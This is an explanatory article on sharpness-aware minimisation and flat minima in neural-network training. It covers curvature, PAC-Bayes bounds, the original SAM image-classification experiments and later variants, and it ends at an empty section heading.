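# Sharpness-aware minimisation: flat minima, generalisation and uses beyond neural-network weights

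## Flat minima and why they might generalise

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a method of training machine-learning models, chiefly neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts a model until its errors on a set of examples are small. SAM also requires the errors to stay small when the model changes slightly. A model with this property is at a flat minimum. Many researchers expect it to do better on new data than a model at a sharp minimum, where a slight change makes the errors much larger. This idea goes back to work by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber at the Technical University of Munich in the 1990s. Since SAM was introduced in 2020, several groups have tried to apply the idea to evolutionary searches, which evolve numbers, formulas, programs or written prompts without computing gradients.

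### Training, overfitting and the generalisation gap

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. A very simple one might predict a patient's blood pressure by multiplying age by one weight, body mass by another, and adding the results. A neural network chains many such weighted sums in layers, with a simple non-linear step between them, and can have millions of weights. Let w stand for the whole list. Training means choosing w to suit n examples whose right answers are on record. A loss function turns each error into a number, for instance the square of the difference between the predicted and the true value, and the training loss is the average:

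L(w) = (1/n) · (sum of the losses on the n training examples)

A low training loss is useful only if the model also performs well on data outside the training set. The generalisation gap is the model's error on new data minus its error on the training data. Researchers can't measure the error on all new data, so they hold back some examples as a test set and estimate the gap as test loss minus training loss.

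A model overfits when its training loss is low but the gap between its training and test loss is large. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an example from a diabetes dataset in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Regression*. They built one set of inputs from every sum of three variables, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and another from every product of three, such as x₁ · x₂ · x₃. The two sets had the same number of inputs, each of the same size, but the products fitted the training data better and the test data worse. Comparing the sizes of the two models would therefore not have shown which one generalised better.

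The difficulty is greater with neural networks, because they often have more weights than training examples. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) stress in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that many different settings of w then reach zero training error, and that some of them generalise badly. To produce such settings deliberately, they trained each network on the same 10,000 correctly labelled photographs, plus a varying number of photographs with random labels. All the networks classified the 10,000 perfectly, but their test error rose with the number of random labels. Training error cannot distinguish these networks, so a theory of generalisation needs some other property of the solution, and flatness is one candidate.

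### The loss surface and its curvature

If a model has only two weights, each pair of values is a point on a map, and the training loss is the height of the ground there. This landscape is the loss surface, and the bottoms of its valleys are minima. The same mathematics applies to a model with a million weights, though nobody can draw its loss surface.

Gradient descent is the usual way down. The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the surface with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. The algorithm takes a small step the opposite way and repeats:

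new w = w − η · ∇L(w)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. In practice, most training programs estimate the slope from a random batch of examples, typically 32 to 512 (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016, *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*). This noisy version is called stochastic gradient descent.

The slope of the loss is zero in every direction at a minimum, so flat and sharp minima differ in their curvature, which determines how quickly the loss rises nearby. For a single weight with loss L(w) = a·w²/2, the curvature is the second derivative, a, and a larger a means a steeper rise. For many weights, the second derivatives form a square matrix, the Hessian H, whose eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. Papers on flat minima often summarise H by its largest eigenvalue, λmax, or by its trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Close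 to a minimum, a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by about ½·δᵀHδ, which extends a·w²/2 to many weights.

Curvature affects which minima gradient descent can settle in. The curve a·w²/2 has curvature a and slope a·w, so each step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. With η = 0.1 and a = 1, the factor is 0.9, and w shrinks steadily towards the minimum. With a = 100, the factor is −9, and each step lands on the opposite side of the minimum, nine times further away. Gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is below 2/η, which is 20 here. *ZENITH* (2026), a paper on automatic learning-rate schedules, uses this threshold to explain why large steps lead to flat minima.

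### Search without gradients

Evolutionary search needs only a way to score candidate solutions, not gradients. It keeps a population of candidates and gives each one a score, its fitness, which may be its training loss. Candidates with good scores become parents. Mutation produces offspring by randomly changing one parent, and crossover does so by combining parts of two. Fitness then determines which offspring enter the next population.

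Genetic programming (GP) applies this recipe to formulas and programs, usually stored as trees. The tree for (x₁ + x₂) · x₃ has a multiplication at the root, with the sum on one branch and x₃ on the other. Mutation replaces a branch with a random one, and crossover swaps branches between two trees. The semantics of a tree is the list of outputs it gives on the training inputs. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the trees x + x and 2 · x both have the semantics (2, 4, 6). Small edits to a tree can change its semantics greatly or not at all, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, GP has no clear equivalent of a network's weights. Defining flatness for a formula therefore requires first deciding what counts as a small change.

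### Worst-case and average sharpness

Sharpness is the rise in training loss when the model changes slightly. Any exact definition has to fix a neighbourhood, meaning the set of slightly changed versions to examine, and a way of turning the many rises within it into one number. For networks the two common choices are these:

worst-case sharpness = max of L(w + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ, minus L(w)

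average sharpness = mean of L(w + δ) over random δ, minus L(w)

In the first formula, ‖δ‖ is the length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and ρ is the perturbation radius. In the second, each weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced SAM, which uses the worst case, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). In *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), Chen and Zhou write its objective as finding the w that minimises the largest value of L(w + δ) within the radius.

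For small changes around a minimum, both measures can be approximated from the Hessian, H. Worst-case sharpness is about ½·ρ²·λmax, because the most harmful change follows the direction of greatest curvature. Average sharpness is about ½·σ²·trace(H). *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the approximation for average sharpness from a second-order expansion of the loss.

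Average and worst-case sharpness can disagree widely. For example, two models might each have 100 weights, the first with curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in the other 99, and the second with curvature 2 in every direction. Their traces are 199 and 200, so with σ = 0.01, which gives random changes a typical length of 0.1, both have an average sharpness of about 0.01. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case sharpness is 0.5 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Real networks can resemble the first model. Keskar and colleagues sampled the loss surface around the sharp solutions in their experiments and found that the loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, for example 5 per cent of the dimensions, and was fairly flat in most other directions.

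Sharpness measures also differ in their details. Keskar and colleagues replaced the ball of radius ρ with a box in which each weight may move by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1), and divided the rise in loss by 1 + L(w). To limit computation, they stopped searching for the worst point after ten iterations, so their figures may be below the true maximum. The radius also matters, because the loss can curve gently at a minimum but rise steeply a short distance away. The Hessian at the minimum does not capture that rise, but evaluating L(w + δ) directly at a larger radius does, so Cheng and colleagues compute sharpness both ways.

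### The shifted curve

In the most familiar argument for flat minima, the training loss is a valley with its lowest point at w = 0. The test loss surface is a little different because the test examples are a different sample. If the test valley has the same shape but lies slightly to one side, the trained model, still at w = 0, is partway up its wall.

Suppose the training loss is a·w²/2 and the test loss is the same curve shifted sideways by 0.1, a·(w − 0.1)²/2. At the training minimum, w = 0, the shift adds a penalty of a·0.01/2 to the test loss. This penalty is 0.005 when the curvature a is 1 and 0.5 when a is 100. For many weights and a shift s, the penalty is ½·sᵀHs, which is at most ½·λmax·‖s‖², where H is the Hessian of the training loss and λmax is its largest eigenvalue. *ZENITH* gives this bound as the reason flatter minima improve test accuracy.

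This picture assumes that each valley keeps its curvature and depth on the new data, and that a sharp valley shifts as far as a flat one. The last assumption matters most. If the sharp valley moved by 0.01 instead of 0.1, its penalty would be 0.005 and the flat valley would lose its advantage. A sharp valley does move less if the new data tilt the curve instead of sliding it, so that the test loss is a·w²/2 − g·w. The test minimum then lies at w = g/a, and a model left at w = 0 has a loss g²/(2a) above it. For g = 0.1, that excess is 0.005 when a = 1 but only 0.00005 when a = 100, so the sharp valley does better in this case.

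Which case is closer to real networks is an empirical question. Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, made the argument more precise and tested it. They assume that each minimum of the training loss has a minimum of the test loss close by, and define s as the vector from one to the other. To second order, the test loss of a fully trained model is then the loss at the test minimum plus ½·sᵀCs, where C is the Hessian of the test loss at its own minimum, so curvature matters only along s. Because s is unknown during training, they recommend low curvature in every direction as a precaution.

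They then trained networks at different "temperatures", the ratio of learning rate to batch size, where higher temperatures gave flatter minima. In a VGG16-type network, the shift grew with temperature, so flatter valleys did move further. Even so, the curvature fell fast enough for sᵀCs to decline, and test loss at the trained weights improved. The flatter minima were also shallower on both training and test data. In a ResNet10 network, the shift shrank as temperature rose, and the training curvature was higher than the test curvature. The simple picture's assumptions of equal shifts, equal depths and equal curvatures each failed in at least one of these experiments, but its conclusion that flatter minima generalise better still held. This is reasonable support in two architectures, though it doesn't explain why the combined effect of shift and curvature should always favour flatter minima.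 The product sᵀCs also has the advantage of staying the same under reparameterisation, a change of parameters that leaves the model's function alone, whereas curvature by itself does not.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) summarises a more geometrical argument for why flat minima might generalise in classifiers. A classifier draws boundaries between classes, and changing its weights moves them. If the loss stays low under all small changes, the boundaries must lie well away from the training points. A new point that resembles a training point is then likely to fall on the correct side.

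### Fewer bits for a flat solution

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Flat Minima* (1997) instead connects flat minima with simplicity, through the minimum description length principle. It defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. Under the principle, a good model compresses the data well without loss, where the compressed size includes the description of the model itself (*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, 2018). Suppose a sender has to transmit the right answers to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can transmit a model and then a list of corrections. An overfitted model needs fewer corrections, but its weights take more bits to describe.

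Weights at a flat minimum take fewer bits to describe because the sender can round them more coarsely. For the earlier curve a·w²/2, assume that the weight lies between −1 and 1 and that a rise in loss of 0.005 is acceptable. With a = 1, the weight can be off by 0.1 in either direction, so ten intervals of width 0.2 cover the range, and specifying one takes about 3.3 bits. With a = 100, the weight can be off by only 0.01, so covering the range takes a hundred intervals, and specifying one takes about 6.6 bits. A stricter tolerance adds the same number of bits to both, so the flatter minimum still saves 3.3 bits per weight. In a network with a million weights, all flatter by this factor of 100, the saving is 3.3 million bits.

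The authors had described an algorithm based on this idea in an earlier conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. The user sets a tolerable training error. Around any w that meets it, the method considers a box with one edge for each weight. Half the length of edge i, written Δwᵢ, is the precision that the weight needs: all the weights may move at once, each by up to its own Δwᵢ, and the error stays tolerable. The number of bits is then

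B(w) = sum over all weights of −log Δwᵢ

and gradient descent minimises the training error plus a multiple of B. With logarithms to base 2, doubling one edge of the box saves one bit. The calculation involves second derivatives, but its cost grows with the size of the network no faster than that of ordinary training.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber required the box to be wide and also to meet a second condition, equal flatness, under which the permitted change in each weight must disturb the outputs by the same amount. They argue that for a box of given volume this yields the shortest expected description of its centre. Keskar and colleagues leave the condition out when they restate the argument, while *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) keeps it. Under equal flatness, weights that matter little to the output receive very wide ranges,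 and whole units drop out of the network.

The early results on small problems were good. One task was classifying noisy points from 200 training examples, where even the best possible rule misclassifies 9.27 per cent of points. Ten conventionally trained networks had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, compared with 0.00 to 0.25 for ten flat-minimum networks. On predictions of the German stock index, the method beat its best competitor by up to 63 per cent on the paper's own performance measure, although one of the three tests had only 24 training examples. Because the algorithm prunes networks as well as seeking flat minima, we cannot tell from these experiments how much of the gain came from flatness.

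To get from short descriptions to good generalisation, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also need two assumptions, which they call "closeness" and "flatness". Closeness means that every minimum of the training error lies near a peak of the weight distribution that would result from training on the complete relation instead of a sample of it. Flatness means that those peaks are not sharp. Flatness nearly assumes the conclusion, because if imprecise weights can capture the true relation, searching among imprecise weights loses nothing. The argument does not apply to a relation that only finely tuned weights can express.

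The description-length argument also has a gap, because the number of bits needed to describe a weight depends on its range as well as its precision. At the same precision, a weight that may lie anywhere between −100 and 100 needs a hundred times as many intervals as one between −1 and 1. The size of the weights therefore matters as well as flatness, and the PAC-Bayes bound shows how to combine the two.

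### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and PAC-Bayes theory yields guarantees of the form: with high probability over the choice of training examples, test error is at most so much. The guarantees concern a randomised model. Before looking at the data, one fixes a probability distribution over weights, the prior. After training one has weights w, and surrounds them with a cloud of noise, so that each prediction uses w + δ with a fresh random δ. Neyshabur and colleagues take a prior centred on zero and let both the prior and the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ for every weight. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound then holds with probability at least 1 − p:

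mean test loss of w + δ ≤ L(w) + [mean of L(w + δ) − L(w)] + 4·√( (‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2n/p)) / n )

L(w) is the training loss of the model without noise. The term in square brackets is the expected sharpness, defined above as average sharpness. Under the root, ‖w‖²/(2σ²) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it equals half the squared length of the weight vector, measured in units of the noise. The logarithm grows with the confidence required of the bound and is usually small. Dividing by n makes the root shrink as the number of training examples grows.

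Larger noise reduces the distance term in the bound but raises the expected sharpness. Suppose the squared norm ‖w‖² is 100. The distance term is 100/0.02 = 5,000 at σ = 0.1 and 100/2 = 50 at σ = 1. With 50,000 training examples and p = 0.05, this change reduces the last part of the bound from 1.27 to 0.14. A value of 1.27 guarantees nothing, because the loss can never exceed 1, but 0.14 is informative. The expected sharpness, which is about ½·σ²·trace(H), grows with the noise more slowly for flatter solutions, so they can tolerate more of it. The table compares two solutions with the same norm and negligible training loss.

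| Noise σ | Distance term | Last part of the bound | Sharpness if trace = 0.1 | Total | Sharpness if trace = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 1.27 | 0.0005 | 1.27 | 0.005 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.26 | 0.0125 | 0.27 | 0.125 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

A solution that tolerates more noise gets a tighter bound. The flatter solution's best bound is 0.19, at σ = 1. The sharper solution tolerates less noise, so its best bound is 0.39, at σ = 0.5.

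Picking the best row after training is not strictly valid, because σ also sets the width of the prior, which must not depend on the data. The original SAM paper, whose own guarantee rests on PAC-Bayes, solves this by fixing a list of priors in advance. It gives the j-th prior a share 6/(π²j²) of the permitted failure probability, and the shares add up to one. This loosens the bound only through the logarithm. Constants also differ between versions of the bound. Cheng and colleagues quote one that would give 0.22 and 0.02 for the last part, instead of 1.27 and 0.14, and Zhang and colleagues omit the factor of 4 from the formula above when they apply it to GP. These differences change how much sharpness counts relative to distance, but the trade-off between them remains.

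Low sharpness alone does not guarantee generalisation, and Neyshabur and colleagues found that sharpness alone does not explain it in practice either. Among their smaller networks, those trained on random labels had lower worst-case sharpness than those trained on true labels, even though a network that memorises random labels learns nothing useful. Sharpness and norm together explained generalisation better. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, the networks trained on random labels needed larger norms than those trained on true labels.

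The bound limits the test loss of the noisy model w + δ, but people deploy w itself. To extend the bound to w, Foret and colleagues assume that adding noise to the trained weights does not lower the test loss on average. They expect this to hold for a finished solution but not for every w. The bound also involves average sharpness, whereas SAM targets the worst case. A low worst-case loss over a large enough radius does imply a low average loss, since nearly all the noise falls within that radius. But a low worst case is a much stricter requirement than a low average. The two models with 100 weights above differed fifty-fold in worst-case sharpness and hardly at all in average sharpness.

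The bound also doesn't show that flatness causes good generalisation, because it is only an upper limit. A low value guarantees a low test loss for the noisy model, but a high value is compatible with any test loss, so a sharp solution may still generalise well. Fan and colleagues found such solutions. They trained networks on all of MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on fractions of it down to 1 per cent, then compared them all on the loss surface of a small fraction. They measured how far each network could move along 500 random directions before the loss passed 0.1, and combined the distances into a volume. The network trained on the small fraction had the largest volume and by far the worst test accuracy. The networks trained on more data sat in smaller, sharper basins of the same surface and generalised much better.

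When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled examples to the training data, the resulting networks still fitted the original examples, but they ended in other sharp minima, which occupied small volumes and generalised poorly. The researchers conclude that, on a given loss surface, flat minima generalise better than most sharp ones, but a few sharp minima generalise better than any flat one. Training seldom finds those few because a minimum twice as wide along each of N weights fills 2ᴺ times the volume, so a search is far more likely to end in a wide one. The few sharp minima that generalise best refute the claim that flatter is always better. But they came from networks trained on additional data, so they leave open whether flatness helps predict generalisation among the solutions that one dataset ordinarily produces.

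Cheng and colleagues point out that a quantity can be worth penalising during training and still fail to explain which trained models generalise. Their example is the squared weight norm. Penalising it often improves test performance, yet rescaling the weights of many networks can change the norm greatly without changing the function they compute. Likewise, higher test accuracy after training with SAM would be evidence for SAM as a training method, but testing whether sharpness predicts the generalisation gap across many trained models takes a different experiment.

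## Sharpness-aware minimisation on image classifiers

SAM makes worst-case sharpness part of the quantity that training minimises. Foret and colleagues tested it on networks that sort images into classes. Their full objective adds a standard penalty on large weights, whose strength λ the user sets, to the highest loss within the perturbation radius:

max of L(w + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ, plus λ‖w‖²

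The researchers derived this objective from their PAC-Bayes bound. With high probability, the test loss is at most the highest training loss within radius ρ of w, plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². Because the exact form of that term depends on details of the proof, they replaced it with λ‖w‖².

For networks of practical size, the bound motivates SAM but gives no useful guarantee, so the case for SAM rests on experiments. According to the proof, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, whenever ‖w‖² is greater than ρ²·(e^(4n/k) − 1), where n is the number of training examples and k the number of weights. With 50,000 examples and a million weights, this happens when ‖w‖ exceeds 0.47ρ. For the bound to stay below 1 at the common setting ρ = 0.05, the whole weight vector would have to be shorter than 0.024, far shorter than in normal trained networks.

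### One step of the algorithm

Finding the exact maximum would be a long optimisation in its own right, and training would have to repeat it at every step. SAM uses a linear approximation instead. Close to w, the loss L(w + δ) is about L(w) + δ·g, where g is the gradient ∇L(w). Among all changes of length ρ, the one that points along g raises this approximation the most:

δ̂ = ρ · g/‖g‖

SAM then computes a second gradient at the perturbed point w + δ̂, returns to w, and takes its step from there:

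new w = w − η · ∇L(w + δ̂)

For example, the loss (10w₁² + w₂²)/2 has curvature 10 along w₁ and 1 along w₂. The starting point is (0.1, 1) and the radius is ρ = 0.1.

1. The gradient is (10w₁, w₂) = (1, 1), which has length 1.414.
2. Rescaling it to length 0.1 gives δ̂ = (0.071, 0.071), so the perturbed point is (0.171, 1.071).
3. The loss is 0.550 at the starting point and 0.719 at the perturbed point.
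4. The gradient at the perturbed point is (1.71, 1.07), and SAM applies it at (0.1, 1).

Ordinary gradient descent would change both weights by the same amount here. SAM changes w₁, the sharp direction, 1.6 times as much as w₂. With a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent moves to (0.050, 0.950) and SAM to (0.015, 0.946). In general, the SAM gradient is about g + ρ·Hg/‖g‖, where H is the Hessian, so SAM enlarges the step most where the curvature is greatest.

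This update leaves out part of the derivative of L(w + δ̂). Because δ̂ depends on w, changing w also changes the perturbation, and the full derivative has a term for that effect. In the example, the missing term is (0.23, −0.02), and including it would change the SAM gradient to (1.93, 1.05). Foret and colleagues dropped the term to save time, because computing it requires second derivatives.

They also trained a WideResNet network with the omitted derivative term included, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For the first half of training, the updates with and without the term pointed in almost the same direction. The directions diverged towards the end, and the network trained with the term had the higher test error. The researchers could not explain this. The result is an early sign that SAM's gains may not come simply from minimising its stated objective,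 since the derivative with the term included follows that objective more closely.

### The original experiments

Foret and colleagues took networks that other researchers had tuned and changed only the training method, from stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to SAM. They ran each CIFAR configuration five times. A SAM step needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as an SGD step. To compensate, they also trained each SGD network for twice as many epochs (passes through the training data) and reported the better of its two scores.

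SAM had the lower average test error in all 30 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For a WideResNet trained for 200 epochs with basic data augmentation (random flips and crops), the error fell from 3.5 to 2.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8 to 16.5 per cent on CIFAR-100. The size of the gain depended heavily on the network's other protections against overfitting. A PyramidNet with basic augmentation improved from 19.7 to 14.6 per cent on CIFAR-100. With stronger augmentation and ShakeDrop, which randomly disturbs the network's layers during training, the same type of network improved only from 10.6 to 10.3 per cent, though this was still the best published result at the time without additional data.

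ImageNet is a much larger dataset, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the test error, in per cent, for ResNets (a common family of image networks) with 50, 101 and 152 layers.

| Network | Training | 100 epochs | 200 epochs | 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 22.9 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-50 | SAM | 22.5 | 21.4 | 20.9 |
| ResNet-101 | Ordinary | 21.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
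| ResNet-101 | SAM | 20.2 | 19.4 | 19.0 |
| ResNet-152 | Ordinary | 20.4 | 20.3 | 20.9 |
| ResNet-152 | SAM | 19.2 | 18.5 | 18.4 |

Comparing the two methods at the same number of epochs gives SAM an advantage, because 100 epochs of SAM take about as much computation as 200 epochs of ordinary training. With equal computation, ordinary training gave ResNet-50 a slightly lower error rate than SAM did (22.3 against 22.5 per cent), but SAM's error rate was still lower by 0.7 points for ResNet-101 and 1.1 points for ResNet-152. SAM's advantage also grew between 200 and 400 epochs, because SAM continued to improve while ordinary training stopped improving or got worse.

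Gains were smaller when the network was already very good. Fine-tuning means briefly training a network on a new dataset after it has learned from a large one. When sharpness-aware minimisation was used for fine-tuning, the error of EfficientNet-L2, one of the strongest image classifiers of the time, fell from 11.8 to 11.39 per cent on ImageNet and from 0.34 to 0.30 per cent on CIFAR-10. The smaller EfficientNet-b7 gained more on some specialised datasets, with error falling from 8.15 to 6.80 per cent on aircraft models and from 1.16 to 0.63 per cent on flowers.

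SAM improved accuracy most when many training labels were wrong. The researchers randomly changed between 20 and 80 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training labels, trained a ResNet-32, and tested it on correctly labelled images. With 60 per cent noise, ordinary training reached 48.2 per cent accuracy and SAM reached 90.5 per cent. With 80 per cent noise, the figures were 26.2 and 77.9 per cent. MentorMix, a more complicated method designed for noisy labels, did slightly better at both levels, with 91.3 and 81.0 per cent.

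Foret and colleagues also checked whether SAM had found flatter solutions. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of training was about 24 with ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM. The ratio of the largest to the fifth-largest eigenvalue also fell from 11.4 to 2.6, so the curvature was less concentrated in one direction. SAM therefore lowered the curvature, but these figures don't show that this caused the lower test error.

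### Smaller groups of examples

The objective above contains a single perturbation for the whole training set, but the experiments computed several at each training step. The program divided a batch of images among several processors, each processor computed a perturbation from its own share, and the program averaged the resulting gradients. In the CIFAR experiments, eight processors shared a batch of 256 images, so each perturbation came from 32 images.

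Foret and colleagues call the corresponding measure m-sharpness, which is the worst-case sharpness computed separately on groups of m examples and then averaged. The value of m can make a large difference, as in a model with one weight and two training examples whose losses are (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2. At w = 0, any move of 0.1 raises one loss and lowers the other, so their average rises only from 0.5 to 0.505. If the worst move is chosen separately for each example, both losses rise to 0.605. The sharpness is therefore 0.005 for m = 2 and 0.105 for m = 1. With small m, the measure also penalises solutions at which the gradients of individual examples point in opposite directions, even when they cancel out.

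When the researchers trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different values of m, smaller groups tended to give lower test error. They then measured m-sharpness in two sets of trained networks from a public competition on predicting generalisation, and smaller values of m predicted the generalisation gap better. This counts against the bound as an explanation of SAM's success, because the bound concerns sharpness over the whole training set, which predicted generalisation less well. The dependence on m also makes results harder to compare, since two teams that use the same radius but split their batches across different numbers of processors are minimising different quantities.

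### Choosing the radius

SAM adds one setting to ordinary training, the perturbation radius ρ. Foret and colleagues set aside 10 per cent of the CIFAR training images, trained with ρ at 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and chose the value that did best on the held-out images. This was usually 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and often 0.1 or 0.2 for CIFAR-100. They recommend 0.05 as a default, which kept much of SAM's benefit in most of their fine-tuning tests. The error in classifying aircraft models, for instance, was 8.15 per cent without SAM, 7.06 with the default and 6.80 with the best radius.

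With noisy labels, however, the choice of radius ρ was critical. In one version of that experiment, the researchers retrained the network from scratch on labels it had predicted. At 60 per cent noise, its error on the held-out images was 47.1 per cent with ρ = 0.05, 8.7 per cent with 0.1 and 23.3 per cent with 0.2. At 80 per cent noise, the best radius was 0.05, and raising it to 0.1 increased the error from 21.0 to 56.1 per cent. The researchers chose the radius using held-out images with correct labels. Someone with a noisy dataset may have no such images, so SAM's results on label noise could be hard to reproduce in practice.

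Researchers still choose the radius in much the same way. Li, Zhou and Bilmes (2025) tried 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. Ratchatorn and Tanaka (2026) used 0.05 for standard SAM in all their experiments in *EMASAM*. Sensitivity to ρ also remains a common complaint. In *Leveraging Extragradient for Effective Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Deep Learning*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a step that explores the nearby loss surface before the perturbation, partly to reduce this sensitivity.

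### Does one uphill step find the worst direction?

In the two-weight example, the worst point within the radius is easy to compute exactly. Its loss is 0.725, slightly above the 0.719 at SAM's perturbed point. The direction from the starting point to this worst point is at 29° to the w₁ axis. The ordinary gradient is at 45°, while the SAM gradient, (1.71, 1.07), is at 32°, much closer to the worst direction.

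Chen and Zhou argue that it makes sense to compute a gradient at one point and apply it at another because a step against the SAM gradient leads more directly away from the worst nearby point than a step against the ordinary gradient. They prove a version of this for a quadratic loss with positive curvature in every direction: if the two gradients are not parallel, then beyond a certain distance from w the loss is higher along the SAM gradient than along the ordinary one. They saw the same pattern when they plotted the loss around a ResNet-18 during training, but the SAM gradient often pointed far from the worst direction, and the size of this error varied during training.

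Taking several uphill steps is an obvious remedy but hardly helps. Foret and colleagues compared one step with two, three and five, over 20 runs each. Extra steps found points with a higher loss near the end of training, but test error on CIFAR-10 was 2.77 per cent with both one step and five, and on CIFAR-100 it fell only from 16.72 to 16.60 per cent. When Chen and Zhou divided the usual radius into four steps, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell slightly, from 80.93 to 80.65 per cent. Their explanation is that a path of several steps can bend. The gradient at its end may point towards higher loss from there, but SAM applies it at w, where the same direction may lead somewhere flat.

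XSAM searches explicitly for the worst direction, the one in which the loss is highest. It measures the loss at a fixed distance along 20 to 40 directions and moves away from the worst one. These directions lie in the plane that contains the SAM gradient and the direction from w to the perturbed point. The best angle in this plane changes slowly, so one search per epoch is enough, and training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 took 2.43 hours, compared with 2.40 for SAM. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, XSAM was 0.15 to 1.0 percentage points more accurate than SAM. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 77.04 to 77.22 per cent. Finding the worst direction more accurately therefore helps, but most of SAM's benefit does not depend on it.

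In a test on CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues found that perturbing the weights along the gradient gave better accuracy than perturbing them by the same length in a random direction.

### Fixing the rise in loss instead of the radius

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, object that SAM measures the wrong thing for most of training. Flatness concerns curvature, but away from a minimum the loss also rises because the surface slopes. To second order, the rise at SAM's perturbed point is

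ρ‖g‖ + ½·δ̂ᵀHδ̂

where the first part comes from the slope and the second from the curvature. In the two-weight example, the slope accounts for 0.141 of the total rise of 0.169, and the curvature for only 0.028. The slope loses its dominance only near a minimum, where the gradient is small.

Their method, LE-SAM, varies the radius so that the slope always contributes the same rise, σ. The radius is σ/‖g‖, with a small constant added to prevent division by zero. In the example, σ = 0.141 would give the usual radius of 0.1. At (0.05, 0.5), where the gradient is half as long, the radius would be 0.2. Because the radius would become very large close to a minimum, the researchers cap it and reduce σ to zero over the last epochs.

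On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 reached 81.51 per cent accuracy with LE-SAM, 80.17 with SAM and 78.31 with ordinary training. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the figures were 77.41, 76.70 and 76.02, so changing the radius during training improved on SAM by about as much as SAM improved on ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, LE-SAM improved on SAM by only 0.08 to 0.33 points.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than these results. They argue that σ is a constant, so the slope no longer affects the update. But their algorithm, like SAM, holds the perturbation fixed while it computes the second gradient, so the slope's contribution still changes with w. The update remains approximately g + ρ·Hg/‖g‖, as in SAM, with a radius that grows when the gradient shrinks. The experiments are therefore better evidence for varying the radius than for the idea that LE-SAM responds to curvature alone.

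### Between the average and the worst case

SAM considers one bad neighbour of w and ignores the rest. Li and colleagues instead give every neighbour some influence, and more to those with a higher loss. Their method, tilted SAM, minimises

(1/t) · log( mean of e^(t·L(w + δ)) over random δ )

At t = 0, taken as a limit, this is the average loss over the neighbourhood. As t grows, it approaches the maximum, which is SAM's objective. For example, if half the neighbours have a loss of 0.1 and half a loss of 0.5, the formula gives 0.30 at t = 0, 0.39 at t = 5, 0.47 at t = 20 and 0.49 at t = 100. For small t, it is roughly the mean loss plus t/2 times the variance, so it penalises neighbourhoods where the loss varies a lot.

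In practice, the algorithm draws three or five random starting points near w and takes an uphill step from each. It then averages the gradients at the resulting points, giving more weight to those where the loss is higher. With three points, each step takes six gradients, compared with two for SAM. Li and colleagues therefore also ran SAM for longer, to match the time their own method took. Most of the apparent gain came from the additional computation. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 76.52 per cent with SAM, 77.40 with longer SAM and 77.78 with tilted SAM. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, tilted SAM did no better than the best existing variants, whose accuracy was within 0.02 points of its own.

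Tilted SAM did find flatter solutions, however. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 342 after ordinary training, 233 after SAM and 141 after tilted SAM. Despite this extra flatness, tilted SAM was only 0.4 points more accurate than SAM trained for longer.

The same experiments show how much SAM's advantage depends on the baseline. With ordinary training, the ResNet-18 that Li and colleagues used reached only 71.39 per cent on CIFAR-100, and SAM added 5.1 points. They kept the learning rate constant, although most image classifiers are trained with one that falls over time. Wang and colleagues, Chen and Zhou, and Ratchatorn and Tanaka all reached about 78 per cent with ordinary training of the same type of network on the same data, and SAM added between 1.9 and 2.4 points.

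### Avoiding the second gradient

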